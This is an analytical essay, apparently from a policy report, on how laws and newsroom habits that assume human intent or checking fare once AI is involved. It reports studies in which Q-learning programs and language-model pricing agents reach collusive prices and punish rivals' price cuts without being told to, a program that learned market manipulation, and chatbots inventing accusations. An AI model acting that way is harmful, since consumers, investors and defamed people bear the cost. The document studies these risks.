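| AI agents would react alike and amplify a crash | | The Bank's argument, which Project Logos is meant to examine |

Professional traders consider autonomous AI trading "a long way off" because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, according to St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*. They know the work better than central bankers do, but they also have an interest in believing that AI can't replace them.

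In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) says that the length of software task that AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024, and that advances in the spring of 2026 had surprised the Bank. Progress at writing software doesn't necessarily carry over to trading, where other people are trying to outwit you, but it still makes an estimate of "a long way off" hard to rely on.

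The two sides may also be talking about different things. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that autonomous programs have done high-frequency trading for years, because it provides plenty of data and quick feedback. They expect AI to spread to slower markets later. The traders seem to mean an agent that could do a human trader's whole job, including dealing with clients.

Agents could make the market more fragile well before then. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that AI assistants and automated advice can make investors' decisions more alike. If traders at many firms ask the same model how to respond to the same news and all follow its advice to sell, the market will fall even though a human approved every trade. Human approval might slow the fall, which would at least give a market-wide halt more time to work.

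## Safeguards that assume wrongdoing is intended

Sarao's offence was to place orders he meant to cancel. If a trading program had discovered the same trick by trial and error, and its owner hadn't noticed, other traders would have lost just as much money, but probably nobody would have committed the crime of spoofing. American laws on price-fixing and defamation have similar gaps, because they depend on what people agreed or knew.

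### The argument

The worry has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some laws punish a harm only if somebody intended it, agreed to it or knew about it.
2. A program that learns from experience can cause the same harm without any intention or agreement.
3. The people who deployed the program may not have intended or agreed to the harm either.
4. The harm can therefore happen without anyone breaking those laws.

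The conclusion follows, but it is narrow, because a different law may still cover the harm. The gap left by a rule that requires intent also matters little in practice as long as nearly everyone who does the damage means to do it.

### Why price-fixing requires an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, forbids any "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Two firms that agree on a price commit a crime even if the price is reasonable, but they do not break this law if each charges a high price because it expects the other to do the same. Economists call this tacit collusion, which the Supreme Court described in 1993 as "not in itself unlawful".

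The main reason is practical. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can read each other's signs. Donald Turner, a Harvard professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued in 1962 that a court can't sensibly order a firm to ignore its rival's price. If the court instead ordered the firm to charge less, the judge would have to decide how much less, and would become a price regulator.

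So the law allows some overcharging. That was tolerable while tacit collusion was rare, which it probably was, because people find it hard to coordinate without talking, especially in groups of more than two or three. With pricing software, tacit collusion could no longer be rare.

The third premise matters less here than it first appears, because an owner who intends to keep prices high can still escape liability. A firm may openly want high prices and buy a program because it keeps them high, as long as it doesn't agree on them with a rival.

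Prosecutors have an easier case when rivals all use the same supplier than when the rivals' programs learn separately, because only with a shared supplier are there contracts they can point to as the agreement. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, for pooling competing landlords' private data. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to limits on its use of such data.

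### How a program learns to punish price cuts

Suppose two stations each choose a high or a low price every day, with these daily profits for the first station:

| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| First station charges the high price | $1,000 | $200 |
| First station charges the low price | $1,400 | $600 |

Whatever the rival charges today, a station earns $400 more by charging the low price. If neither station thinks ahead, both charge the low price and earn $600 each. Now suppose that the rival responds to a price cut by charging the low price for two days, and that both stations then return to the high price. A station that cuts its price earns $1,400 on the first day and $600 on each of the next two, for a total of $2,600. It would earn $3,000 over the same three days by keeping the high price, so the cut no longer pays.

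An impatient station would still profit from the cut. If it values a dollar tomorrow at d dollars today, it gains $400 now and loses $400 × (d + d²) later, so the cut is worthwhile when d is below about 0.62.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would find such a strategy by themselves. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of estimates of how much profit each action will bring in the long run. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered both firms' prices from the previous round, so its table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round it updated the entry it had just used:

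new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on the future, like d above. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly often chose the price with the highest estimate. The δ term makes the estimates in the table reflect punishment. A price cut earns a good profit this round, but if the rival responds with a low price, the next round has a poor estimate, which lowers the estimate for cutting.

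Nobody told the programs to collude, and they had no way to communicate. Yet they earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over normal competition. They kept prices high by punishing price cuts. When one program undercut the other, both charged low prices for a limited time, then gradually raised them again. Collusion was still substantial with three or four firms, though less than with two.

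High prices alone would have been weaker evidence of collusion, because a program that has failed to learn its best strategy can also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore lowered δ, the weight the programs gave to future profits. The extra profit fell from over 80% of a cartel's to 16% when δ was 0.35, as one would expect if the threat of punishment was holding prices up. It rose slightly again at even lower values of δ, which doesn't fit that explanation. They suspect that changing δ also disturbed the learning.

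### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that bought it, so they looked for stations whose pricing had changed abruptly in several ways at once. About 30% of stations had changed in this way, mostly in mid-2017. A station might have bought the software because its profits were already changing, so they used adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict adoption by each station.

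Stations' margins rose after they adopted the software, but only if they had competitors nearby. In the 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues reported that in places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. If margins had risen simply because the software predicted demand better, stations without a competitor should have gained too.

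This makes the second premise plausible outside a simulation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers couldn't see how the software worked or whether it punished price cuts. Both stations may also have had the same supplier, which would make the case more like RealPage's. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, write only that adoption "may have softened competition".

### Whether the training is realistic

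Calvano and colleagues' programs typically needed about 850,000 rounds to stabilize. A shop that changed its price once a day would need more than 2,300 years to complete that many rounds. Even at one change a minute, it would need about 19 months. The rival, the costs and the customers would have to stay much the same throughout. Each program would also have to try thousands of bad prices on real customers while it learned.

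Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They chose a slow method because it is simple to analyse, and they point out that prices began to rise long before the learning was complete. A firm could also train its program in a simulated market first, although the program might then have to unlearn some of what it had learned there. The German results suggest that some real software doesn't need centuries to learn. In the 2020 version of the study, margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted the software.

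Language models are a better answer because they come already trained. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) lists long training and the risk of exploitation by competitors as the practical barriers that these models might avoid. In the main experiment, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market over a few hundred rounds. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small, apparently innocent changes to the wording of their instructions substantially changed how high the prices went.

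That last result matters for the third premise, because an owner could raise prices by accident. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a later experiment with four models from different providers, instructs each model to maximise its firm's cumulative profit over the long run, as any shareholder might instruct a human manager.

However, a simplified simulated market makes collusion easier. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most earlier studies used identical or nearly identical agents, whereas real firms use different models, instructions and data. Tacit collusion is harder to sustain when one firm's program gives little weight to future profits or can't see its rivals' prices. The objection about training is now weak, but nobody has shown that language models keep prices high in a real market.

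### Spoofing

Congress banned spoofing in the futures markets in 2010 and defined it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel" before anyone can accept. The CFTC, which enforces the ban, said in 2013 that recklessness is not enough to violate it. The ban has to depend on intent because honest traders cancel most of their orders too. A dealer who offers to buy at $10.00 will withdraw the offer when bad news arrives, and someone watching the screen can't easily tell this from spoofing.

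Proof of intent has usually come from what people said and did. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, was the first person convicted under the ban, in 2015. The programmer who wrote his software told the jury that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as a decoy. If a program had learned to use decoys by itself, there would have been no such conversation to testify about.

Programs can in principle learn to manipulate markets. Takanobu Mizuta reported in 2020 that one had done so while searching for profitable strategies in an artificial market, although its builder hadn't asked it to. No real trading program is known to have done this without its owner's knowledge, but that is weak reassurance because such a case would be hard to recognise.

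The third premise is weaker for spoofing than for price-fixing. An owner who looks at the records, sees thousands of large orders that the program always cancels, and leaves it running would have trouble denying intent. American courts can also treat someone who deliberately avoids finding out as if they knew. A separate CFTC rule against manipulation by deception also covers recklessness, so the gap mainly protects owners who are careless but not reckless.

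### Trading programs that hold back

Trading programs might also collude by learning to trade less. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several speculators know something about an asset's true value. They share a larger profit if they all buy modestly, because heavy buying makes the price jump towards that value and leaves little profit. But as with the petrol stations, each is tempted to take more than its share.

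Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs and found that the programs earned higher profits than they would have under competition, "without agreement, communication, or intent". Prices also became less efficient, so other investors learned less from them. This happened in two ways.

- Price triggers: if few trades are random, an unusually large price movement is a sign that somebody has traded too heavily. The other programs respond by trading heavily themselves for a while, which punishes the cheat. Dou and colleagues found this where random trading was low and many investors paid no attention to the information that the speculators had.
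- Over-pruning: suppose that a program tries a large order a few times, and each time random trades happen to turn the price against it. Its estimate for large orders falls, so it stops placing them and never discovers that it was unlucky. If all the programs make this mistake, they all trade cautiously and all profit from it.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. For price triggers, this is mainly a dispute about words, because economists use "collusion" for any system of rewards and punishments that keeps prices up. But over-pruning, a shared mistake that happens to be profitable, doesn't meet the economists' definition either, since nobody punishes anyone.

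Over-pruning should be less durable than price triggers, unless every firm uses similar software and nobody tries anything else. A newcomer who placed large orders could take profits from over-cautious programs without provoking retaliation, but programs that use price triggers would retaliate.

The objection about training applies here too. Yang (2025), discussing the paper at a workshop on AI in finance, notes that it examines the programs after their learning has stabilised. Fast traders can complete a million rounds much sooner than a petrol station can, but markets seldom stay the same for that long. There is no financial equivalent of the German petrol study, so for now this is a well-explained possibility.

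### False statements by chatbots

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, a public figure who sues must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence, or carelessness. Both rules protect newspapers that make honest mistakes. Both also assume that a person chose to publish the statement, but a chatbot can invent an accusation that nobody at the company that runs it has seen.

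In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary falsely included an embezzlement accusation against Mark Walters, a radio host. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds: a reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters had suffered no loss. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that Walters admitted he had suffered no loss and that he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

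The ruling on fault matters most for the argument. Walters said that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would make things up. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's reply that this would amount to "strict liability, not negligence", meaning that OpenAI would be liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. The court also noted that Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, so a plaintiff with better evidence might win.

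*Walters* was an easy case for OpenAI because the only person who read the accusation didn't believe it. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks a similar claim would also be hard to win in England, where the claimant has to show serious harm. She adds that the court's view of what readers believe may become harder to defend as people trust chatbots more.

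The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has a stronger claim against Google. He says its AI products falsely called him a sex offender and a criminal, among other things. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case. According to *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a plaintiff must ultimately show that the particular people responsible for a publication acted with actual malice. Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements in his lawsuit came later. If the letters listed the same falsehoods and reached the people who could stop them, those people knew the statements were false.

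The ruling doesn't establish that any of this happened, because at this stage Delaware courts ask only whether the plaintiff's story is possible. Adams even accepted for now a claim that Google had deliberately biased its AI against Starbuck. Starbuck got that claim from the chatbot, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). This is very poor evidence, since a chatbot that generates false accusations can also generate a false confession.

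A complaint is nevertheless a simple way to give the company the missing knowledge. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that the company's knowledge is what counts, regardless of the AI's. But a complaint does nothing about the harm done before it arrives, and victims may never learn that a chatbot has accused them in a private conversation. Chatbots also vary their answers, so a company that has blocked one false story may not know about the next.

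A claim by the solar company Wolf River Electric could be more revealing, because it concerns a search summary that ordinary customers might have believed. The company says Google's AI falsely reported that the state attorney general was suing it, and puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. The only notable ruling so far was procedural. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota court because Google had missed a deadline, The Volokh Conspiracy reports.

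German courts can order someone to stop making a false statement without first finding them at fault. On 28 May 2026 a Munich court used this power against Google because its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two publishers to subscription scams. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the court reasoned that some of the accusations appeared on none of the web pages the summary cited, so the publishers couldn't have sued those websites, and nobody would be responsible if Google wasn't. The court also held that labelling the text as AI-generated was not enough, because casual readers don't check the sources. Google can be fined up to €250,000 each time it repeats the claims.

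It is too early to say that German courts are converging on this view, as Vetrugno (2026) does in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, citing rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* reports that a Berlin court decided in early June, in a different context, that AI Overviews are just another kind of search result and that Google has only limited liability for them. Google is appealing against the Munich ruling, and the Hamm case may go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

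### Judging carelessness or effects

The main objection to this argument is that the law doesn't have to require proof of intent. Courts stopped requiring it for adulterated food in the nineteenth century, and they could do the same for software and ask instead whether the owner was careless or whether the forbidden effect occurred.

To judge carelessness, a court needs to know what a careful owner would do. Calvano and colleagues' experiment suggests that an owner could test a pricing program by putting it in a simulated market, forcing a rival to cut its price, and seeing whether the program retaliates. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should ban pricing programs with such collusive properties, even if their owners never agreed to anything. The test would miss over-pruning, which involves no retaliation, and a language model might pass under one set of instructions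 but collude under another.

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, prohibits any order in financial markets that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, expressly including orders from trading programs. A regulator can impose a fine without proving intent. For some other conduct, such as spreading false information, the regulator has to show that the person knew or ought to have known that it was false, which is closer to a test of carelessness. Criminal penalties generally require a guilty state of mind.

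British regulators could already do this under an earlier law. In 2008 they fined the share dealer Winterflood £4 million for its part in trades that distorted a small company's share price. Winterflood argued that it hadn't meant to mislead anyone, and the Court of Appeal ruled in 2010 that this didn't matter.

However, the rule can also cover honest conduct. Suppose a dealer wants to buy 1,000 shares and doesn't know which of five exchanges will have a seller. It offers to buy 1,000 on each, and cancels the other four offers when one succeeds. The exchanges briefly show demand for 5,000 shares, which is a false signal. The dealer has a legitimate reason, but under the regulation it must also show that it followed an "accepted market practice". European regulators have formally accepted very few such practices.

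In practice, regulators don't fine every dealer who cancels orders, so honest firms depend on the regulators' judgment. There seems to be no reliable count of how often that judgment is wrong. Some dealers may protect themselves by placing fewer or smaller orders, which would leave fewer buyers when prices fall.

| Question for the court | Who escapes | Who might suffer unfairly |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone intend it or agree to it? | An owner whose program learned it alone | Few people, since the proof is demanding |
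| Was the owner careless? | An owner who tested the program properly | An owner whose tests look inadequate only in hindsight |
| Did it have the forbidden effect? | Very few owners | A dealer who cancelled orders for honest reasons |

Europe hasn't taken the same approach to price-fixing. EU competition law also requires an agreement or a "concerted practice", and the European Court of Justice held in 1993 that similar prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. A test based only on effects would punish a petrol station for matching a nearby competitor's price.

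An effects test does less damage if the first penalty is mild. The Munich order has little effect on Google unless it repeats the accusations, so a mistaken ruling would do limited harm. A market regulator could order a firm to switch off a program that sends misleading signals, and fine the firm only if it kept using the program. This approach is much harder to apply to high prices, because whoever orders a firm to stop overcharging has to specify the right price, which is the problem Turner identified in 1962.

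## Safeguards that assume editors check the news and readers punish errors

Defamation law covers only some newspaper errors. Newspapers have to prevent most of the others themselves, because a government that can punish journalists for mistakes can also use that power against journalists it dislikes. The United States gives the press especially strong protection. In 1974 its Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from election candidates they had attacked.

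Journalism therefore relies mostly on its own habits. Reporters check facts with their sources, and editors read articles before publication. Newspapers name the writer in a byline and print a correction if the article turns out to be wrong. Britain and many other countries have press councils, which hear complaints against publishers that have chosen to join.

| Safeguard | Assumption |
|---|---|
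| Editing | An article costs so much to write that a careful reading adds little to the bill |
| Bylines | The writer is a real person whom the editor can find, and who would suffer for lying |
| Corrections and complaints | Readers know who published an error and can go elsewhere |

### Articles that cost less than editing

Half an hour of editing adds only an eighth to the labour on an article that took a reporter four hours. If a program writes the article in a minute, that half hour is nearly the whole cost, so a publisher that skips it can produce far more articles for the same money.

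In November 2022, the technology website CNET began using an AI program to draft short explanations of personal finance. Its editor-in-chief said that a human editor reviewed each one before publication, Vice reported. Yet one article told readers that $10,000 saved at 3% would earn $10,300 in the first year, when it would earn $300. After outsiders pointed out errors, CNET reviewed all 77 articles and corrected 41 of them, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. Many of the corrections were minor, such as completing a company's name, but the editors had clearly not been reading the drafts closely enough. CNET didn't publish a similar audit of articles that its staff had written unaided, so nobody knows how much worse the AI drafts were.

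In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer carried a summer reading list in which more than half of the books did not exist. A freelance writer had used AI to compile it for King Features, a company that sells ready-made sections to newspapers. The Sun-Times's owner told 404 Media that nobody there had reviewed the section, and that it had not reviewed such sections before (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) points out that readers couldn't tell the section came from outside, because its cover carried only the newspaper's name and the section's title.

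The old practice was fairly safe as long as writers had to find books in order to recommend them. AI removed the need to find them, as it did with cases for lawyers. But King Features says it had a strict rule against using AI to create content and that the writer didn't disclose using it, so the writer also broke a rule.

Some publishers now produce so many articles that careful editing is hardly possible. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under a single name on the business site Quartz on 8 October, or one every nine minutes in an eight-hour day. The reporter's usual output is probably about 20,000 words a day, which an editor could read in an hour and a half but could not check. Publishing without an editor can cost even less. A journalist at 404 Media paid $365.63 for an automated news site that published 53 articles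 in one day, including an uncredited copy of the journalist's own reporting.

### Errors that get past careful newsrooms

The clearest case of 2026 came from the New York Times, one of the best-staffed newspapers in the world. On 14 April it quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's opposition, calling members of parliament who had switched parties "turncoats". He had not said this. An AI tool had presented its summary of his views as a quotation, and the paper's Canada bureau chief had used it without checking. The quotation ran on page A7 and stayed online until 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

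Newspaper editors don't usually look up each quotation. They have relied on reporters to copy it from the speech or a transcript, but a reporter working from an AI summary may never look at either.

The newspaper chain McClatchy uses an AI tool to rewrite its journalists' articles for different audiences. In April 2026, the tool's version of a Sacramento Bee article about allegations against a congressman mixed up the experiences of different women. The reporters had reviewed the text but missed the error. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) suggests the tool may have created work for reporters, who now have to look for mistakes they would never have made themselves. Reporters probably find a rewrite of their own article hard to check because nearly all of it is right.

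Outsiders often find these errors. Futurism's *Drawing Lines* reports that a software engineer noticed that the technology site Ars Technica had quoted him saying things he never said, and that the site retracted the article and fired the reporter. In 2024, a reporter at Wyoming's Powell Tribune noticed suspicious quotations in a rival paper, the Cody Enterprise (Fortune, 2024). But many American towns have only one newspaper or none, and when a quoted person is invented, there is no real person to complain. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent errors about real people who read the news.

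### Writers who don't exist

In 2025 several publications bought articles from Margaux Blanchard, a freelance journalist who seems not to exist. Wired published a feature about couples who married inside video games, and Business Insider ran two personal essays, one about having a first child at 45. Tobitt could not trace most of the people named in Blanchard's articles (*Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, 2025).

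Blanchard then pitched Dispatch, a magazine of long-form reporting, a story about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado where people trained to investigate deaths. Its editor, Jacob Furedi, found no such town and asked to see the public records requests that Blanchard claimed to have made. Blanchard ignored him. Wired had already become suspicious when Blanchard insisted on an unusual method of payment. Wired later admitted that the article had not been properly fact-checked or read by a senior editor, though a new contributor's work should generally get both checks. Business Insider eventually removed 38 essays by various supposed authors.

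Journalists invented stories long before AI. Stephen Glass fooled the fact-checkers at the New Republic in the 1990s by forging his own notes. But this took him a lot of work, and he had a desk in the office and a career to lose. Someone posing as an invented freelancer doesn't risk a career in the same way and can use a chatbot to do the forging.

Chatbots have also changed the economics of pitching. Suppose that editors accept 2% of a hoaxer's pitches and pay $230 for each article, the rate Business Insider reportedly pays. Two hundred pitches would earn $920. Not counting the time spent writing the articles, the hoaxer would earn less than $5 an hour if each pitch took an hour to write, and $92 an hour if a chatbot cut that to three minutes. City AM's *Mass hallucinations* quotes an editor at a British tabloid who says AI-written pitches now arrive in "a blizzard".

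Editors tend to trust a writer whom other editors have published. The Canadian magazine Policy Options accepted an article from "Daniel Robson" partly because his name had appeared in other Canadian publications, which its editor called a "trust cascade". The magazine withdrew the article when it could not resolve its doubts about who he was (Policy Options, 2026). If each editor relies on the previous ones, a writer with ten bylines may never have been checked. The Ottawa Citizen, which had published Robson three times, asked to meet him. He said he was in France and could communicate only by email because of dental surgery.

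The hoaxer may want influence rather than money. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that people in Iran used ChatGPT to help place almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, under seven false names. One small Florida newspaper didn't verify the writer because the article came from a think tank that regularly sent it columns. Editors can't see the accounts that produced the text, as OpenAI could.

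Sometimes the publisher itself deceives readers. Brown Brothers Media, which owned sites such as Space Daily, has admitted that before May 2026 its bylines did not identify real people and that some of the biographies contained false credentials. *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* (Waugh, 2026) describes a company that kept using a real journalist's name after dismissing them. Better checks on freelancers would not help, because the people who should do the checking are responsible for the fraud. Only readers, rivals or someone with power over the publisher can punish the fraud.

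### The 2025 audit of American newspapers

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, estimated how common AI writing is, which can't be judged from scandals. They ran Pangram, the detector that Shah and Levy used on court complaints, on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. It labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, for a total of 9.1%.

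The share was 9.3% at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. It also varied by owner, from less than 1% at Hearst's newspapers to more than 15% at Boone Newsmedia's. Among articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, it was 31%. We would expect this pattern if newspapers with less money for reporters and editors rely more on AI.

At the Washington Post, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, the detector flagged AI text in 4.6% of opinion articles but only 0.7% of other articles from the same months. Politicians, executives and other guests wrote most of the flagged opinion pieces, while the regular columnists hardly used AI. So at the newspapers with the most editors, AI text was more common where their own staff did less of the writing.

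Russell and colleagues then checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for any disclosure of AI use. Seven articles had one. The researchers found no public policy on AI at 186 of the newspapers.

They also checked 100 articles labelled as AI-generated and 100 labelled as human-written, and found at least one invented or false claim in 41 of the AI articles and 5 of the human ones. The samples were small, and the difference may not be entirely due to AI. If newspapers with few editors publish more of the AI articles, the human-written articles in those newspapers may also contain more errors than average.

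The audit has other limits. Two members of the team run the company that makes the detector. False alarms are unlikely to explain the main result. At the error rate outside researchers found, they would account for only about 150 of the 17,059 flagged articles. A more serious problem is that the detector can't tell how a journalist used AI. A reporter who spent a week on an investigation and then asked a chatbot to tidy up the prose could get the same label as one who invented the whole story. The sample also leaves out print-only newspapers and most newspapers without an automatic news feed.

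Newspapers have a reason not to disclose that they use AI. *Journalism in the Age of AI* (Lewis, Zamith and Dodds) describes a 2025 survey of 12,000 people in six countries, in which 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI and 62% with news made entirely by people. Other research finds that readers consider the same article less credible if it has an AI label. A newspaper therefore loses some trust if it discloses its use of AI, and usually loses none if it says nothing. Readers say they care how newspapers make the news, but at present they rarely have the information to act on that concern.

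### When readers don't visit the publisher

AI assistants, which include chatbots and the summaries above search results, answer questions about the news directly. This changes what a newspaper gains from being accurate. In a simple model, checking an article is worth the money if

q × N × s × v > C

Here q is the chance that the check prevents an error, N is the number of readers, s is the share of them who would notice the error and stop reading the newspaper, v is what each of those readers is worth, and C is the cost of the check.

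Suppose an article has 10,000 readers, and a check that costs $30 of an editor's time has a 20% chance of preventing an error. One reader in 500 would notice the error and leave, and each reader is worth $10 a year to the newspaper. The check saves 0.2 × 10,000 × 0.002 × $10 = $40 on average, so it is worth doing. If a third of the readers use an AI assistant instead of reading the article, the saving falls to about $27, which is less than the check costs. The share of readers who leave may also fall, since someone who reads a summary of five newspapers may not know which of them made the mistake.

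According to Lewis and colleagues, traffic from Google's unpaid search results to more than 2,500 websites fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025. At that rate, a newspaper that gets half its visits from Google would have lost about a sixth of its readers, and the check in the example would still be just worthwhile. AI summaries are the main suspected cause, but the figure doesn't separate their effect from that of other changes to search. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of searches without an AI summary and 8% of searches with one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1%. This doesn't prove that summaries reduce clicks, because Google may show them mainly for simple questions that people would not have researched further.

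Quartz's owner has behaved much as the model predicts. Waugh reports that Quartz's newsletters, which go to known subscribers, appear to contain original journalism, while the website consists mostly of AI-assisted rewrites. A subscriber can cancel, so v is high. A visitor who arrives from a search engine and leaves after a minute is worth very little and probably won't come back either way.

The Reuters Institute found in 2025 that only 7% of people who follow news online used AI assistants for it each week, and 15% of those under 25. The share has probably risen since, because weekly use of ChatGPT doubled in a year in some countries.

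AI companies might also become customers who care about publishers' accuracy. In April 2025, The Washington Post agreed to let ChatGPT show its journalism, with links. An AI company that paid for news could compare publishers' error rates far more systematically than any reader could, and drop the inaccurate publishers. Whether any company does this is unknown.

### What assistants do to the news

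A newspaper's reputation helps readers only if they can tell which newspaper a story came from. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how well four AI assistants reported and attributed the news (*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about current affairs in 14 languages and assessed the answers.

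AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of the assistants' answers about the news had a significant problem. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of answers, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated facts. Google's Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant gave about the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%, so Gemini's poor results raised the overall figure.

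The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they compete with the assistants for the same audience. Their journalists also decided which problems counted as significant. In an earlier BBC study, more than half of the answers had significant problems. The EBU and BBC report improvements since then, but caution against comparing the two studies directly. The results are from 2025, and newer models are probably more accurate.

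Some errors come from what an assistant is allowed to read, and better models will not fix those. In October 2026, a McGill University political scientist told Canadian members of parliament that Quebec voters could not get the most accurate election information from chatbots because the province's news outlets don't let chatbots use their articles, according to Global News' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear*. The outlets have a good reason to refuse, since they earn nothing from readers who never visit their sites, but voters who rely on chatbots get worse answers as a result.

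Wrong attributions harm careful publishers in particular. If an assistant invents a claim and credits it to the BBC, the BBC may lose the reader's trust over something it never published. Meanwhile, a newspaper that makes a real mistake escapes blame when an assistant repeats the mistake without naming the newspaper.

### Who is responsible, and who sees the correction

A reader who finds an error in a newspaper can complain to the editor. The New York Times took 17 days to correct the Poilievre quotation, but a named reporter should have checked it, and the correction is on the same page as the article. When an AI assistant makes the error, the reader can complain to the company that runs it, but no editor chose those words, and another reader who asks the same question may get a different answer. Courts disagree about how far the company is liable, and most errors don't defame anybody.

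Newspapers rarely corrected their errors even before AI. Scott Maier of the University of Oregon asked people who had appeared in local newspaper articles whether the articles were accurate. He reported in 2007 that newspapers had corrected fewer than 2% of the articles with factual errors. Most of these errors were probably small, and many sources never asked for a correction. Still, the low rate makes it hard to argue that readers regularly learned of mistakes before AI.

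Assistants could make this better or worse. An assistant that looks up the article each time will find the corrected version, whereas a newspaper can't update copies it has already printed. But assistants don't usually notify people they have already misinformed. Other publishers may also have repeated the error. Mashable and Fast Company both followed up the Wired story about video game weddings, and after the small Florida newspaper removed the column, it was still on another Florida newspaper's website.

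Some publishers avoid corrections. McClatchy deleted the sentence about the women without telling readers. It said an editor had found it unclear who had made a statement. CJR calls the deletion an apparent violation of the company's policy.

After Futurism exposed Brown Brothers Media's invented writers in September 2026, Google seemed to start suppressing the company's websites, and the company reportedly stopped publishing. Google can punish a publisher much more quickly than scattered readers can, but it doesn't have to explain its decisions, and it competes with publishers for readers through its own summaries.

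### New rules for newsrooms

Publishers have responded mainly with rules about AI, and the rules differ a lot. In August 2026 the Financial Times added a note to a Harvard professor's article because he had used AI to shorten his draft, which the newspaper's code forbids. Less than two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal defended an article that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI. Its opinion editor said nobody could doubt the article expressed Druckenmiller's genuine opinion.

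The Journal's test is more relevant than the Financial Times's rule as a safeguard against falsehood. Druckenmiller is a real person who stands behind the article, whoever chose the words. The Financial Times's rule may protect the quality of the writing and readers' expectations, but a person can still sign a false article written without AI. However, the Journal's test works only for well-known contributors, and it doesn't show that anyone checked the facts.

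In May, the New York Times reminded its freelancers not to submit anything that AI has generated or modified. The paper said the reminder was unrelated to the Poilievre quotation, which had come from a staff member. Ars Technica's new rule more directly addresses the cause of its false quotations. It bars reporters from using AI to extract or summarise material that they then attribute to a named source. Like the courts' certificates, the rule still depends on people following it when they are in a hurry.

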